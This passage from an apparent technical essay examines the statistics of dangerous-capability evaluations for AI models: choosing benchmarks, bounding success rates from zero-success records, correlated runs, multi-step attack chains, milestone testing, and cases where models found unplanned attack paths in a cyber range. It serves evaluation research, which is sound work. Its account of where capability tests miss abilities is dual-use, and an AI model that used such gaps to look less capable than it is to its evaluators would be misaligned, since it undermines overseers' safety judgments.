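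A second sensor rule, entropy, adds the test that the chosen ones predict worst. That test is often unlike the others, so it is of little use for predicting them. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) found that entropy also trailed badly when choosing a single benchmark. Saha and colleagues took their 15 tests from an early release of Smola's code and used the mutual information rule for their main results, so a better choice of tests might have reduced their errors somewhat.

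Careful selection helps most when the evaluator can run only one or two tests. On MMLU, the best single subject predicted 86% of the variance in the others, compared with 75% for a random subject. With ten subjects, the figures were 95% and 91%.

When Smola allowed only 1% of MMLU's questions, a method that weighed each subject's predictive value against its length explained 84% of the variance. A method that ignored length explained 37%, less than random selection did (71%). Developers who use a cheap test to decide when an expensive one is worth running should therefore compare tests by predictive value per dollar.

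All of this requires enough earlier models to estimate the correlations. In the table of 83 models, the estimated correlations implied that five well-chosen tests would explain 76% of the variance, but predictions on held-out models were slightly worse than guessing the average. The table was missing so many scores that the selection method had picked up coincidences. In the table of 118 models, careful selection was no better than random selection when it used only a tenth of the models to choose the tests.

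A safety evaluator with results from a dozen models is in much the same position. A calculated limit of 76% means little until the evaluator has checked it on models whose results were not used to calculate it.

Item response theory, which test designers use for school and professional exams, selects individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. In its common form, the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty *b* is

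*p* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

where *a* measures how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones. METR's time-horizon formula has the same shape, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

Adaptive testing uses this formula to choose each task based on earlier results. The information a task gives about ability is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of success. A task with a 95% chance of success gives less than a fifth as much. If *a* = 1, measuring ability to within a standard error of 0.4 takes 25 tasks at a 50% chance of success, or 132 at 95%.

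An adaptive test can therefore save a lot of money, but the precision it adds is in measuring general ability, and this cannot lift the prediction of a particular untested task above *c*²/*r*. Smola also cites a comparison by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which random questions combined with a regression beat most selection methods based on item response theory. Those methods got worse when new models were better than the old ones, which is the usual situation in a test for new dangers.

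### When no earlier model could do the task

Methods based on past scores have nothing to work with when no earlier model had the ability in question.

If every earlier model scored zero on a task, the scores have no variance and their correlation with other tests is undefined. An S-shaped curve fitted to all-zero scores could begin to rise just above the ability of the strongest model tested, or far beyond it. Item response theory can't estimate the task's difficulty either, so Liu and colleagues left out the hacking challenges that no model had solved.

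In one of Saha and colleagues' trials, the selection method chose a test that only two earlier models had taken. A held-out model scored 15 standard deviations above their average, and the regression's error for that whole group of models roughly doubled. Such a score would be essentially impossible under a bell curve, so the small probabilities calculated above are trustworthy only for abilities on which many models have been tested.

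Using a wider range of ordinary benchmarks does not solve the problem of predicting an untested capability. Tests that Smola chose without considering a particular group of benchmarks predicted scores on that group no better than randomly chosen tests. Zhu concludes that if a set of benchmarks does not test an ability at all, evaluators need evidence from outside the set.

One way to make predictions without past scores is to examine what a task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which rates tasks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. All 18 scales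 run from 0 for no demand to "5+" for the highest.

A language model rates each task on every scale by following written instructions. For example, a task might tell a story in which someone moves a marble while a character is away, then ask where she will look for it. That task might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A tested model that can handle only level 2 on an ability will probably fail a task that demands level 4 on it, even if the model is strong in everything else.

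Zhou and colleagues gave each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks 18 ratings and ran 15 models on the questions. For each model, they trained a statistical predictor that uses a question's ratings and a measure of how easy its answer is to guess to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly.

They scored the predictor by taking one question the model got right and one it got wrong, and checking how often the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. They compared it with a language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions, and with a simpler method based on which words appear:

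| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Words in the question | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the ratings lost less accuracy on unfamiliar material than the alternatives did, which matters when evaluating untested abilities. The predicted probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, differing from actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average. In the supplement to their April 2026 Nature article, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that observational scaling laws can predict scores only for benchmarks already in their data, while ADeLe can predict performance on questions that the model has never attempted.

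Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes these predictions as accurate. That is a fair description for familiar material but overstates accuracy on new benchmarks, where the predictor puts a pair of questions in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. The predictor is useful for estimating how often a model will succeed over many tasks, but much less useful for ruling out success on a particular one.

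Predictions lost accuracy on new benchmarks mainly for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the best performer in the study, predictive accuracy fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the drop is mainly due to gaps in their data, because the 20 benchmarks covered too few combinations of demands. They also point to a shortage of very hard questions. The best models often succeeded even at level 5, so there were too few failures to show where their abilities ended. Today's models are stronger than o1 and would fail even fewer of the questions.

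ADeLe is attractive for dangerous capabilities mainly because someone can rate a task without performing it. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, points out that judging how hard it is to build a working web page is often easier than building one. In principle, evaluators could rate the steps of growing a dangerous virus without asking any model to attempt them.

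But they would be relying on ratings developed for text questions. The first version of the scales doesn't cover images or navigation, and the co-author lists planning and carrying out long tasks among the abilities still to add. A virus protocol or a week-long cyberattack depends heavily on those abilities, so a low predicted chance of success could simply mean the scales left out what the model was good at.

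The co-author also acknowledges that the approach assumes the present list of mental abilities is fairly complete and that advanced AI won't develop "very alien capabilities". If a future model could attack computer systems in a way that resembled nothing in human psychology, evaluators using human-based scales might rate the task as far too hard for it.

Even for familiar abilities, the scales end at 5+, so a task slightly beyond current models and one vastly beyond them get the same rating. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of instructions to distinguish levels 5 to 10, but researchers still need to check those levels against models that sometimes succeed at such tasks. Until then, evaluators who need to know whether a model has a new dangerous ability must test that ability directly or use the closest safe proxy.

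## What a record of no successes proves

An inability argument in a safety case is the argument that a model could not cause the harm even if nothing stopped it from trying. It relies on the claim that the model can do none of the tasks in the universe the evaluation samples from, which a single success would refute. Failures cannot prove this claim unless evaluators test every task, but they can support an upper bound on the share of tasks the model can do.

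### The rule of three

Suppose a model can do a share *p* of the tasks in the universe, and an evaluator tests it on *n* tasks drawn at random. The model fails each one with probability 1 − *p*, so it fails them all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that can do 1% of the tasks will fail 299 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. An evaluator who sees no successes in 299 tasks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%.

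For other sample sizes, the bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small.

| Random tasks, all failed | Upper bound on the share the model can do |
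|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These figures are upper bounds, not estimates. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it can make a side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, after ten failures the upper bound is 26%, even for a model that cannot do any of the tasks.

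The formula does not include the correlation between abilities, and neither does the formula for a general score's margin of error. Weak correlation makes a record of no successes weaker evidence only if someone picked the tasks by hand.

### Ten runs of one task

Evaluators often run each task several times, but counting every run as a separate trial can make the bound on the success rate misleadingly low. Thirty tasks run ten times each would count as 300 trials and give a bound of 1%.

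The value of the extra runs depends on the within-task correlation, ρ, which measures how similar the results of two runs of the same task are. It is 1 if the model always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others, and 0 if the model is equally likely to succeed on every task. It differs from the inter-task correlation, which compares different models.

If a single run has variance *v*, two runs of the same task have covariance ρ*v*. The average of *m* runs then has a variance of *v*[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]/*m*, compared with *v*/*m* for independent runs. Dividing the total number of runs by the extra factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information:

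effective sample size = total runs / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.8, the 300 runs count as 300 / 8.2, or about 37 trials, and the bound is about 8%. Running each task only once would have given a bound of 9.5%, so the other 270 runs lowered it by only about 1.5 percentage points. Unlimited runs of the same 30 tasks would never count as more than 30 / 0.8 = 37.5 trials.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that this correction is only approximate when there are no successes, because it adjusts the variance and not the probability of seeing none. Kaur recommends letting each task have its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For the 30 tasks, that gives a bound of about 6%, well above 1%. If the model instead succeeds about 80% of the time on a few tasks and never on the rest, the bound is 7.8%.

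A correlation of 0.8 is fairly high for AI agents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times per question on two benchmarks. On FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.71. On GAIA, which requires reasoning and tools, it was between 0.30 and 0.77. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where its success rate was 6.6%. At a correlation of 0.30, the 300 runs would count as about 80 trials, and the bound would be 3.7%.

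An evaluator cannot estimate ρ from a record with no successes. If every run fails, there is no variation to divide between tasks and runs, so the evaluator has to use a value from other tasks or models.

More mechanical tasks can produce higher correlations. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), Zhang and Martinez had seven open models each judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On the balanced half of their test, the ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a 225-item test of cultural values, used a setting that makes models answer almost identically each time. Counting its 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

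Similar tasks cause the same problem as repeated runs. Many test prompts are variations on a template, and Kaur calculates that a correlation of only 0.1 within families of 25 prompts reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one. At the extreme, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's Zero Energy range count as only one trial in a sample of company networks, so the ceiling on its success rate across such networks is 95%.

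When the total number of runs is fixed, it is better to use more tasks than to repeat each task more often. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks run four times each have a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks run 40 times each. Their example implies a correlation of about 0.83 between runs of the same task, which is higher than any they measured, but at 0.5 the reduction would still be 65%.

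Repeating tasks helps find abilities that work only occasionally, which matter because an attacker can also try again. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, one run has a 10% chance of revealing it and ten runs have a 65% chance. Even so, 300 tasks run once each without a success would put an upper limit of 9.9% on the share of such tasks, while 30 tasks run ten times each would put it at 14.6%. Repetition makes sense mainly when a new task costs much more than another run.

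### A low average can hide solvable tasks

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the model's average success rate across the whole universe of tasks. Suppose the universe has 10,000 tasks and the model fails every task in a random sample of 300. It might still be able to do 97 of the others, because a random sample of 300 would miss all 97 slightly more than 5% of the time. If it could do only ten, the sample would miss all ten 74% of the time.

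Ruling out smaller numbers of solvable tasks quickly becomes impractical:

| To rule out this many solvable tasks or more | Tasks to test out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

To be 95% confident that a model can't do even one task in a set, an evaluator must test 95% of the set. When the set is large, a sample with no successes therefore can't, in practice, establish that the model can do none of the tasks.

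Whether this matters depends on who chooses the task. A success rate below 1% is reassuring if users bring tasks at random and most of them are equally harmful. An attacker can try many approaches and keep the one that works, so a few solvable tasks may be enough. (A multi-step attack counts as one task here, and failing it does not show that the model failed every step.)

One remedy is to concentrate testing on the tasks where a success would be worst. If experts can identify the 500 most worrying tasks, and the model fails all 300 in a random sample of them, then at most three of the 500 are solvable, at the same confidence. The sample provides no statistical evidence about the other 9,500 tasks, and the experts may have chosen the wrong 500.

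All these numbers require random selection, but the suites on which companies report no successes are mostly hand-picked. Suppose all 300 tasks involve website flaws, and tasks of this kind make up a tenth of the task universe. A model that fails every website task and can do everything else would record no successes, though its true success rate is 90%. Kaur argues more generally that a clean result on one distribution of tests places no limit on the harm rate under another, unless the evaluator can justify an assumption linking the two.

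Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The prompts within a set resembled one another 3.1 to 3.5 times as much as they resembled the queries. That shows the sets don't represent ordinary use, but attackers' requests may also look quite different from ordinary ones. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

Evaluators can get closer to random selection by listing possible targets, techniques and tools, then randomly choosing combinations of them. The bound then applies to the listed combinations, but it doesn't show whether the list covers the danger.

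### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

A 95% bound is not a 95% probability that the model is safe. That probability also depends on what the evaluator thought beforehand. Kaur deals with this by comparing two hypotheses, one in which a risky model produces harmful answers at a rate *p*ᵤ, and one in which an acceptable model produces them at a lower rate *p*ₛ. The probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis, divided by its probability under the second, is the likelihood ratio:

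Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

After the test, the odds that the model is risky are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio Λ, so a ratio near 1 means the result barely changed the odds.

Kaur applies the formula to AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests. If a risky model would answer one request in 1,000 and an acceptable model one in 2,000, a clean result has a ratio of 0.77. If both hypotheses were equally likely before the test, this result lowers the probability that the model is risky from 50% to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability falls to 7%. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore quite informative about common harms but nearly useless for rare ones.

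Solving for *n* gives the number of clean trials needed to reach a chosen ratio τ:

*n* ≈ −ln τ / [*p*ᵤ(1 − *r*)]

where *r* is *p*ₛ/*p*ᵤ. Kaur would set τ by the costs of the two possible mistakes. A regulator who considers the hypotheses equally likely, and releasing a risky model 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, needs a ratio of 0.01. With *r* = 0.5, that takes 915 clean trials if the risky rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

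If no one can run more than 100,000 trials, a record of no successes cannot halve the odds when the risky rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. The derivation is sound, but this boundary depends on Kaur's choices. Requiring a tenfold change in the odds would move it to one in 22,000. An inability argument compares the risky model with one that never succeeds, so *r* is 0 and the boundary for halving the odds is about one in 144,000.

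Kaur remarks that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. This needs qualifying. A risky model would be expected to give about five harmful answers and an acceptable one between two and three, so both results favour the acceptable model, the clean one more strongly. By contrast, one genuine success refutes an argument that a model lacks an ability.

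Kaur also writes that a clean result is almost no evidence about whether a model is capable of the harm at all, "whatever *n* is". By Kaur's own formula, this is true only when *n* is much smaller than 1/*p*. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of recording no successes in 520 trials.

Making a test more discriminating is usually a more efficient way to gain evidence than enlarging it. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which experts keep adapting their attempts to what the model does, would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then lower the odds that the model is risky ninefold. AdvBench-style prompts with success rates of 0.1% against risky models and 0.05% against acceptable ones would need about 4,400 trials without a success to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable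 models, five failed campaigns would lower the odds only 7.6-fold. Kaur's rates are illustrations, not measurements of any real campaign.

The campaign counts as one trial because each attempt depends on the ones before it. Counting 100 adaptive prompts as 100 independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. The evaluator also has to try the campaign on a model known to have the ability, to learn how often it would succeed. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

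Kaur studies harmful outputs, not capabilities, and a model may refuse 520 requests that it could have fulfilled. The formula carries over to capability tests if the rates describe how often a model succeeds when it tries. Capability tests may even distinguish capable models from incapable ones more easily, since a model that lacks an ability should almost never pass a well-scored test of it. In that case, if a campaign would reveal the ability in 90% of capable models, finding no successes cuts the odds that the model has it to about a tenth of what they were.

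### Estimating what the sample missed

A sample can also indicate how much of the universe it has missed. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen:

unseen share ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 reports of real cyberattacks at random, sorts them by technique and finds 30 techniques that appear only once. The next report then has about a 10% chance of involving a technique missing from the sample. This estimate comes from treating one of the 300 reports, picked at random, as if it were the next one. Its technique is missing from the other 299 only if it is one of the 30 reports whose technique appears once, and the chance of picking one of those is 10%.

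This helps evaluators check coverage, which is how fully the tested tasks represent the ways the harm could come about. If the evaluator builds one task for each technique in the sample, a model that fails them all is still untested on the techniques used in about 10% of attacks. The check doesn't involve the model, so evaluators can do it before testing begins.

With few observations, though, the guarantee on the estimate's accuracy is weak. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a theorem by McAllester and Ortiz that bounds the error for any distribution of types. At 95% confidence, the bound is 30 percentage points for 300 observations and 5 for 10,000. The error is usually smaller than the bound, but that is not enough for a safety case that requires a guarantee.

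The answer also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the types. "Phishing" may appear 50 times, while each particular kind of phishing email appears once. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) used a related measure, the share of data that falls into types with fewer than five examples. They applied it to data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 types and raised the measure, which reached about 95% with still finer types. They found about the same figure in hospital records and take this as a sign that the problem is general, but they had only 275 admissions, so most diagnoses were bound to be rare.

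Software testers use the method in fuzzing, which feeds a program millions of randomly altered inputs to try to make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each path that an input takes through the program as a type. In one example, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours without a crash, and 447 paths appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, it was 0.8 in a million.

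Böhme treats these figures as upper limits on the risk of finding a new vulnerability, since an undiscovered crash must lie on an undiscovered path. With no crashes in 63.6 million inputs, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the crash rate of about 5 in 100 million, which is 149 times lower than the Good–Turing estimate. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for showing whether the search is still finding new behaviour, and so whether it is worth continuing.

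Both calculations assume independent inputs from a fixed distribution, but fuzzers adapt to what they find. In Böhme's example, the share of the code reached by the fuzzer rose from 70.5% to 83.3% between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, although the forecast was 71.7%. The results also apply only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a related method for deciding when to stop testing. It gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure. The developer can check this bound after every session and stop as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary 95% bound would not be valid if used this way. They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 categories. The chance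 of a new kind of failure started at about 15% and fell slowly. Certifying that it was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, because so many kinds of failure were rare.

The method requires sessions drawn independently from actual use. Developers may test some kinds of task more often than they occur in use, but only if they know how much more often and correct for it. Li, Hays and colleagues also point out that their bound doesn't account for how bad a failure is, so it can't rule out a very rare catastrophe. They consider this a limit of any approach based on sampling.

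Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, came closer to measuring ability. They asked nine models tens of thousands of times to name mathematical theorems, removed the invented ones, and used the rare answers to estimate how many more each model could name. One version of GPT-4o named 702 of an estimated 1,189 theorems. According to the paper's summary, models typically express 20% to 50% of their knowledge, but the share was above 50% in 21 of the 36 cases in its main results.

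These totals are uncertain because they are predictions for 100 times as many queries. Böhme notes that ecologists normally advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample. The totals also include only what the same prompt could eventually draw out, so they miss knowledge that appears only with a better prompt or further training.

For dangerous capabilities, the hardest assumption to meet is that the observations come from the relevant population. A random sample of past cyberattacks can show how many techniques human attackers were using beyond those in the sample. But an AI model may succeed with a technique that no human attacker has tried, which could not have appeared in the sample even once.

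## Chains of steps and alternative routes to harm

Most serious harms take several steps, and an attacker can usually choose between several routes. When abilities are weakly correlated, a model is less likely to have every ability that a given route needs, but more likely to be able to complete at least one of many routes.

### All of four abilities, or any one of four

Suppose a harm involves four abilities, and a model has each of them with probability one half. How dangerous the model is depends on whether the harm needs all four or any one of them, and on how the abilities go together:

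| | Independent | Correlated at 0.5 | Always occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has all four | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| Model has at least one | 94% | 80% | 50% |

The model has two of the four abilities on average in every column.

For the middle column, scores on the four abilities follow bell curves, and an ability counts as present if its score is above average. The scores correlate at 0.5 if each one is a random number of its own minus a fifth random number that all four share. All four scores are then above average only if the shared number is the smallest of the five, which happens one time in five.

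Real threats combine both patterns, since there are several routes and each has several steps. With ten routes of four steps each, and a 50% chance at every step, the chance that the model can complete at least one route is:

| | Routes independent | Routes succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Steps within a route independent | 48% | 6% |
| Steps within a route succeed or fail together | 99.9% | 50% |

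The 6% would apply if all ten routes used the same four unrelated skills. The 99.9% would apply if each route drew on its own field of knowledge, and a model either knew a field well enough for all four steps or didn't know it at all. Evaluators can't tell which case they face from the average correlation for a whole suite, so they need to know which abilities correlate with which.

Alternative routes also weaken predictions about untested abilities. A model predicted to be 1 unit below a danger threshold had a 1.5% chance of being over it when abilities correlated at 0.79, and 8.3% when they correlated at 0.48. If there are ten such abilities, any one of which is enough for the harm, and the prediction errors are independent, the chance that the model is over at least one threshold is

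1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁰ = 14%, or 1 − (1 − 0.083)¹⁰ = 58%

Independence is a reasonable starting assumption here because the predictions already account for general ability, leaving only task-specific errors. If several routes depend on the same narrow skill, their errors overlap and the true figure is lower, though it can't fall below the chance for a single route.

A somewhat wider margin offsets a large number of routes. At a correlation of 0.79, keeping the combined chance at 1.5% takes a margin of about 1.4 units for ten routes and 1.7 for a hundred. At a correlation of 0.48, keeping it at 8.3% takes about 1.7 units for ten routes and 2.3 for a hundred. These margins, like the earlier probabilities, depend on the assumption that prediction errors follow a bell curve.

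### Testing the step that every route needs

If every route to a harm passes through one hard step, the chance of the harm can't be greater than the chance of passing that step. This holds however strongly the abilities correlate and however good the model is at everything else. An evaluator can then test that step thoroughly instead of sampling broadly.

The evaluator still has to sample different versions of the step. If the bottleneck is breaking into a well-defended server and a model fails on 299 randomly chosen ones, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model can break into fewer than 1% of such servers. If some routes rely on deceiving an employee instead, the evaluator has to test both steps and add the two bounds.

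Cyber evaluators look for bottlenecks by dividing attacks into stages. The Frontier Model Forum describes a process that starts from the worst outcomes, draws on historical attacks and expert surveys, and produces scenarios that each specify an attacker, a technique and a sequence of stages. Evaluators can then build tests for particular stages.

Google DeepMind researchers tried to measure which phases are hardest. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated the working days and expenses for each phase, assuming a colleague of median skill who used no AI tools. The researchers converted the days into money and defined a bottleneck as any phase that took at least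 10% of an attack's total cost:

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious software | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19% |
| Stealing data or doing damage | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw to get in | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the software | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling it remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Installing it | 2 | 3% |

The typical attack had two or three bottlenecks by this definition, and no phase was a bottleneck in all 13. The 10% bar is also low, because if seven phases used equal resources, each would take 14%. The study serves its purpose of showing where AI could save attackers the most effort, but it doesn't identify a step that would stop every attack if a model failed it. Even if AI eliminated all the work in the most resource-intensive phase, the average attack would still take 64% of the original resources.

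Rodriguez and colleagues then chose 50 challenges that tested the bottleneck skills and gave them to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from that time. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malicious software, 11% on gathering information and 6.25% on exploiting flaws. If success on one challenge is unrelated to success on the next, the model would complete a chain of one random challenge from each group 0.08% of the time. However the successes are correlated, the rate could not exceed 6.25%, the figure for the weakest skill. Testing only the weakest skill would therefore give a valid upper bound, though here it might be about 75 times too high.

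An AI's weakness at one step offers less protection when someone else can do that step. *On Jaggedness* (2026), a short essay, treats a chain's output as the product of its steps and assigns each step to a human or an AI, whichever is better at it. Suppose an AI succeeds at three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a person with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. If the steps are independent, the AI alone completes the chain 8% of the time and the person alone 4%. If the person takes over the third step from the AI, the two together complete the chain 73% of the time. A step is therefore a bottleneck for misuse only if neither the model nor its user can do it and the user can't buy it from anyone else.

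### Routes that no human would take

The Google experts estimated costs for a person working without AI. A phase that takes people a lot of work may take a model little, and an attack that uses a model may not need to follow the human sequence. *On Jaggedness* predicts that people will build new sequences of tasks from steps that AI does well. The essay is mainly about economic work, but attackers have the same incentive. They need only one sequence that avoids the model's weaknesses, even if it would be extremely laborious for a human team.

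AISI's Zero Energy range, which has no planted weaknesses, provides some evidence that models can find routes nobody planned. According to Constantin, AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got through using attack paths AISI had not intentionally placed. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

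That is good evidence against an inability argument that covers only the routes the test designers know about. It is weaker evidence for routes alien to humans, because skilled human intruders also find paths that a network's designers missed.

The test also skipped part of the chain. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. They therefore started much like an attacker who already has a foothold, and no security team was watching for them. If getting in or escaping notice is the bottleneck in a real attack, these results don't show that the models can get past it. AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

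A more broadly defined bottleneck is harder for unexpected routes to bypass, but it requires evaluators to test more tasks. "Writes a convincing phishing email" is easy to test, but many routes to harm don't require it. "Obtains permission to change data on the target machine" covers far more routes, including ones nobody has thought of, but also a much larger and more varied set of tasks. The broadest bottleneck, "causes the harm", covers every route, but testing it means sampling the whole universe of tasks. Bottleneck testing saves effort only when there are good reasons, such as physical or logical constraints, to believe that a fairly narrow step is unavoidable.

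### Starting a test in the middle

A model that gets stuck at the beginning of a long task never attempts the rest, so its failure may provide no information about the hardest step. For example, in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to obtain information it would need later in an attack, which made it seem bad at reusing information.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a way around this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their milestone method divides a task into ordered subtasks and starts the model at each one, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The chance of completing the task is then

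P(all) = P(first) × P(second, given first) × P(third, given first two) × …

Suppose a task has four milestones and a model passes each one 20% of the time. It completes the whole task 0.16% of the time, or once in 625 runs. Forty runs of the whole task would very probably all fail. Ten runs from each milestone would produce about eight successes altogether, enough for a rough estimate of the rate.

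This formula holds even when the steps are correlated, because each factor is conditional on success at the previous steps. However, the prepared starting points may not be realistic. A human usually prepares them, and a model may do better or worse when it continues from a person's tidy notes than from its own.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared milestone estimates with actual success rates on ten tasks, mostly from the GAIA benchmark. The models were run 100 times on each complete task and 100 times from each milestone, starting from states that earlier runs had reached. When a run had to pass every milestone in order to count as a success, with the milestones taken in sequence, the milestone method worked well, and nine of the ten actual success rates fell inside its 97.5% intervals. When only the final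 answer mattered, its estimates were too low, and seven of the ten actual rates fell outside the intervals.

The models sometimes reached the right answer without following the milestones, so the problem of alternative routes also arises within a single task. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks whose steps depend on each other. They expect larger underestimates in messier work, such as debugging a large program, which may have several sensible starting points.

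Phuong and colleagues also proposed a method for estimating a model's success rate on tasks it can't complete alone. At each step, an expert picks the most promising of several actions the model suggests. The further down the list the expert has to look, the more the formula lowers the estimate. But it halves the estimate even when the expert picks the first suggestion, so a model that needed no correction over ten steps would get an estimated success rate of one in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the true rates.

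Testing tasks separately can also overestimate risk. In *CyScenarioBench*, the security company Irregular reports that models often do well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. A model that passes every separate task but can't connect them is less dangerous than its scores suggest, although Irregular concludes that testing tasks separately underestimates risk. Connecting the steps is an extra ability, and tests that use prepared starting points partly remove the need for it.

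### What forty failures certify

Even accurate milestone results describe only a single attempt, while an attacker or an autonomous model can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what zero successes at every milestone imply about a long campaign. The answer depends heavily on what happens after a failure.

Their main example comes from Phuong and colleagues' tests of whether a model could spread and sustain itself. One task had four milestones, and two early Gemini models, 1.0 Pro and 1.0 Ultra, each failed every milestone in all ten runs. If a model passed each milestone with probability *p*, the chance of its forty failures would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. This equals 2.5% when *p* is 8.8%, so at 97.5% confidence we can rule out only success rates above about that level.

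Suppose first that every failure sends the model back to the beginning. It must then pass all four milestones in a row. From any given starting point, the probability of this is 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. Count each try at one milestone as an attempt. A campaign of *B* attempts has *B* − 3 places where such a run could start, so the chance of completing the task is at most (*B* − 3)/16,600, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof raises this limit to 185.

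Now suppose the model keeps its progress after a failure, so it needs only four successes in total. At a success rate of 8.8%, it has a 0.8% chance of completing the task in ten attempts and a 1.2% chance in eleven. From the same forty failures, evaluators can therefore limit the risk to 1% for at most ten attempts. For a hundred attempts, they can't rule out a 98% chance of completion, compared with less than 0.6% if every failure resets progress.

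One saved checkpoint halfway through the task lowers Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' general bound from 169 attempts to 20, because a failure then sends the model back only to the start of the current half.

The gap widens for longer campaigns. To certify a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures if progress resets and 16 million if it doesn't. The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of attempts when the model keeps its progress, but only with the fourth root when progress resets, in which case 16 times as many attempts require twice as many tests.

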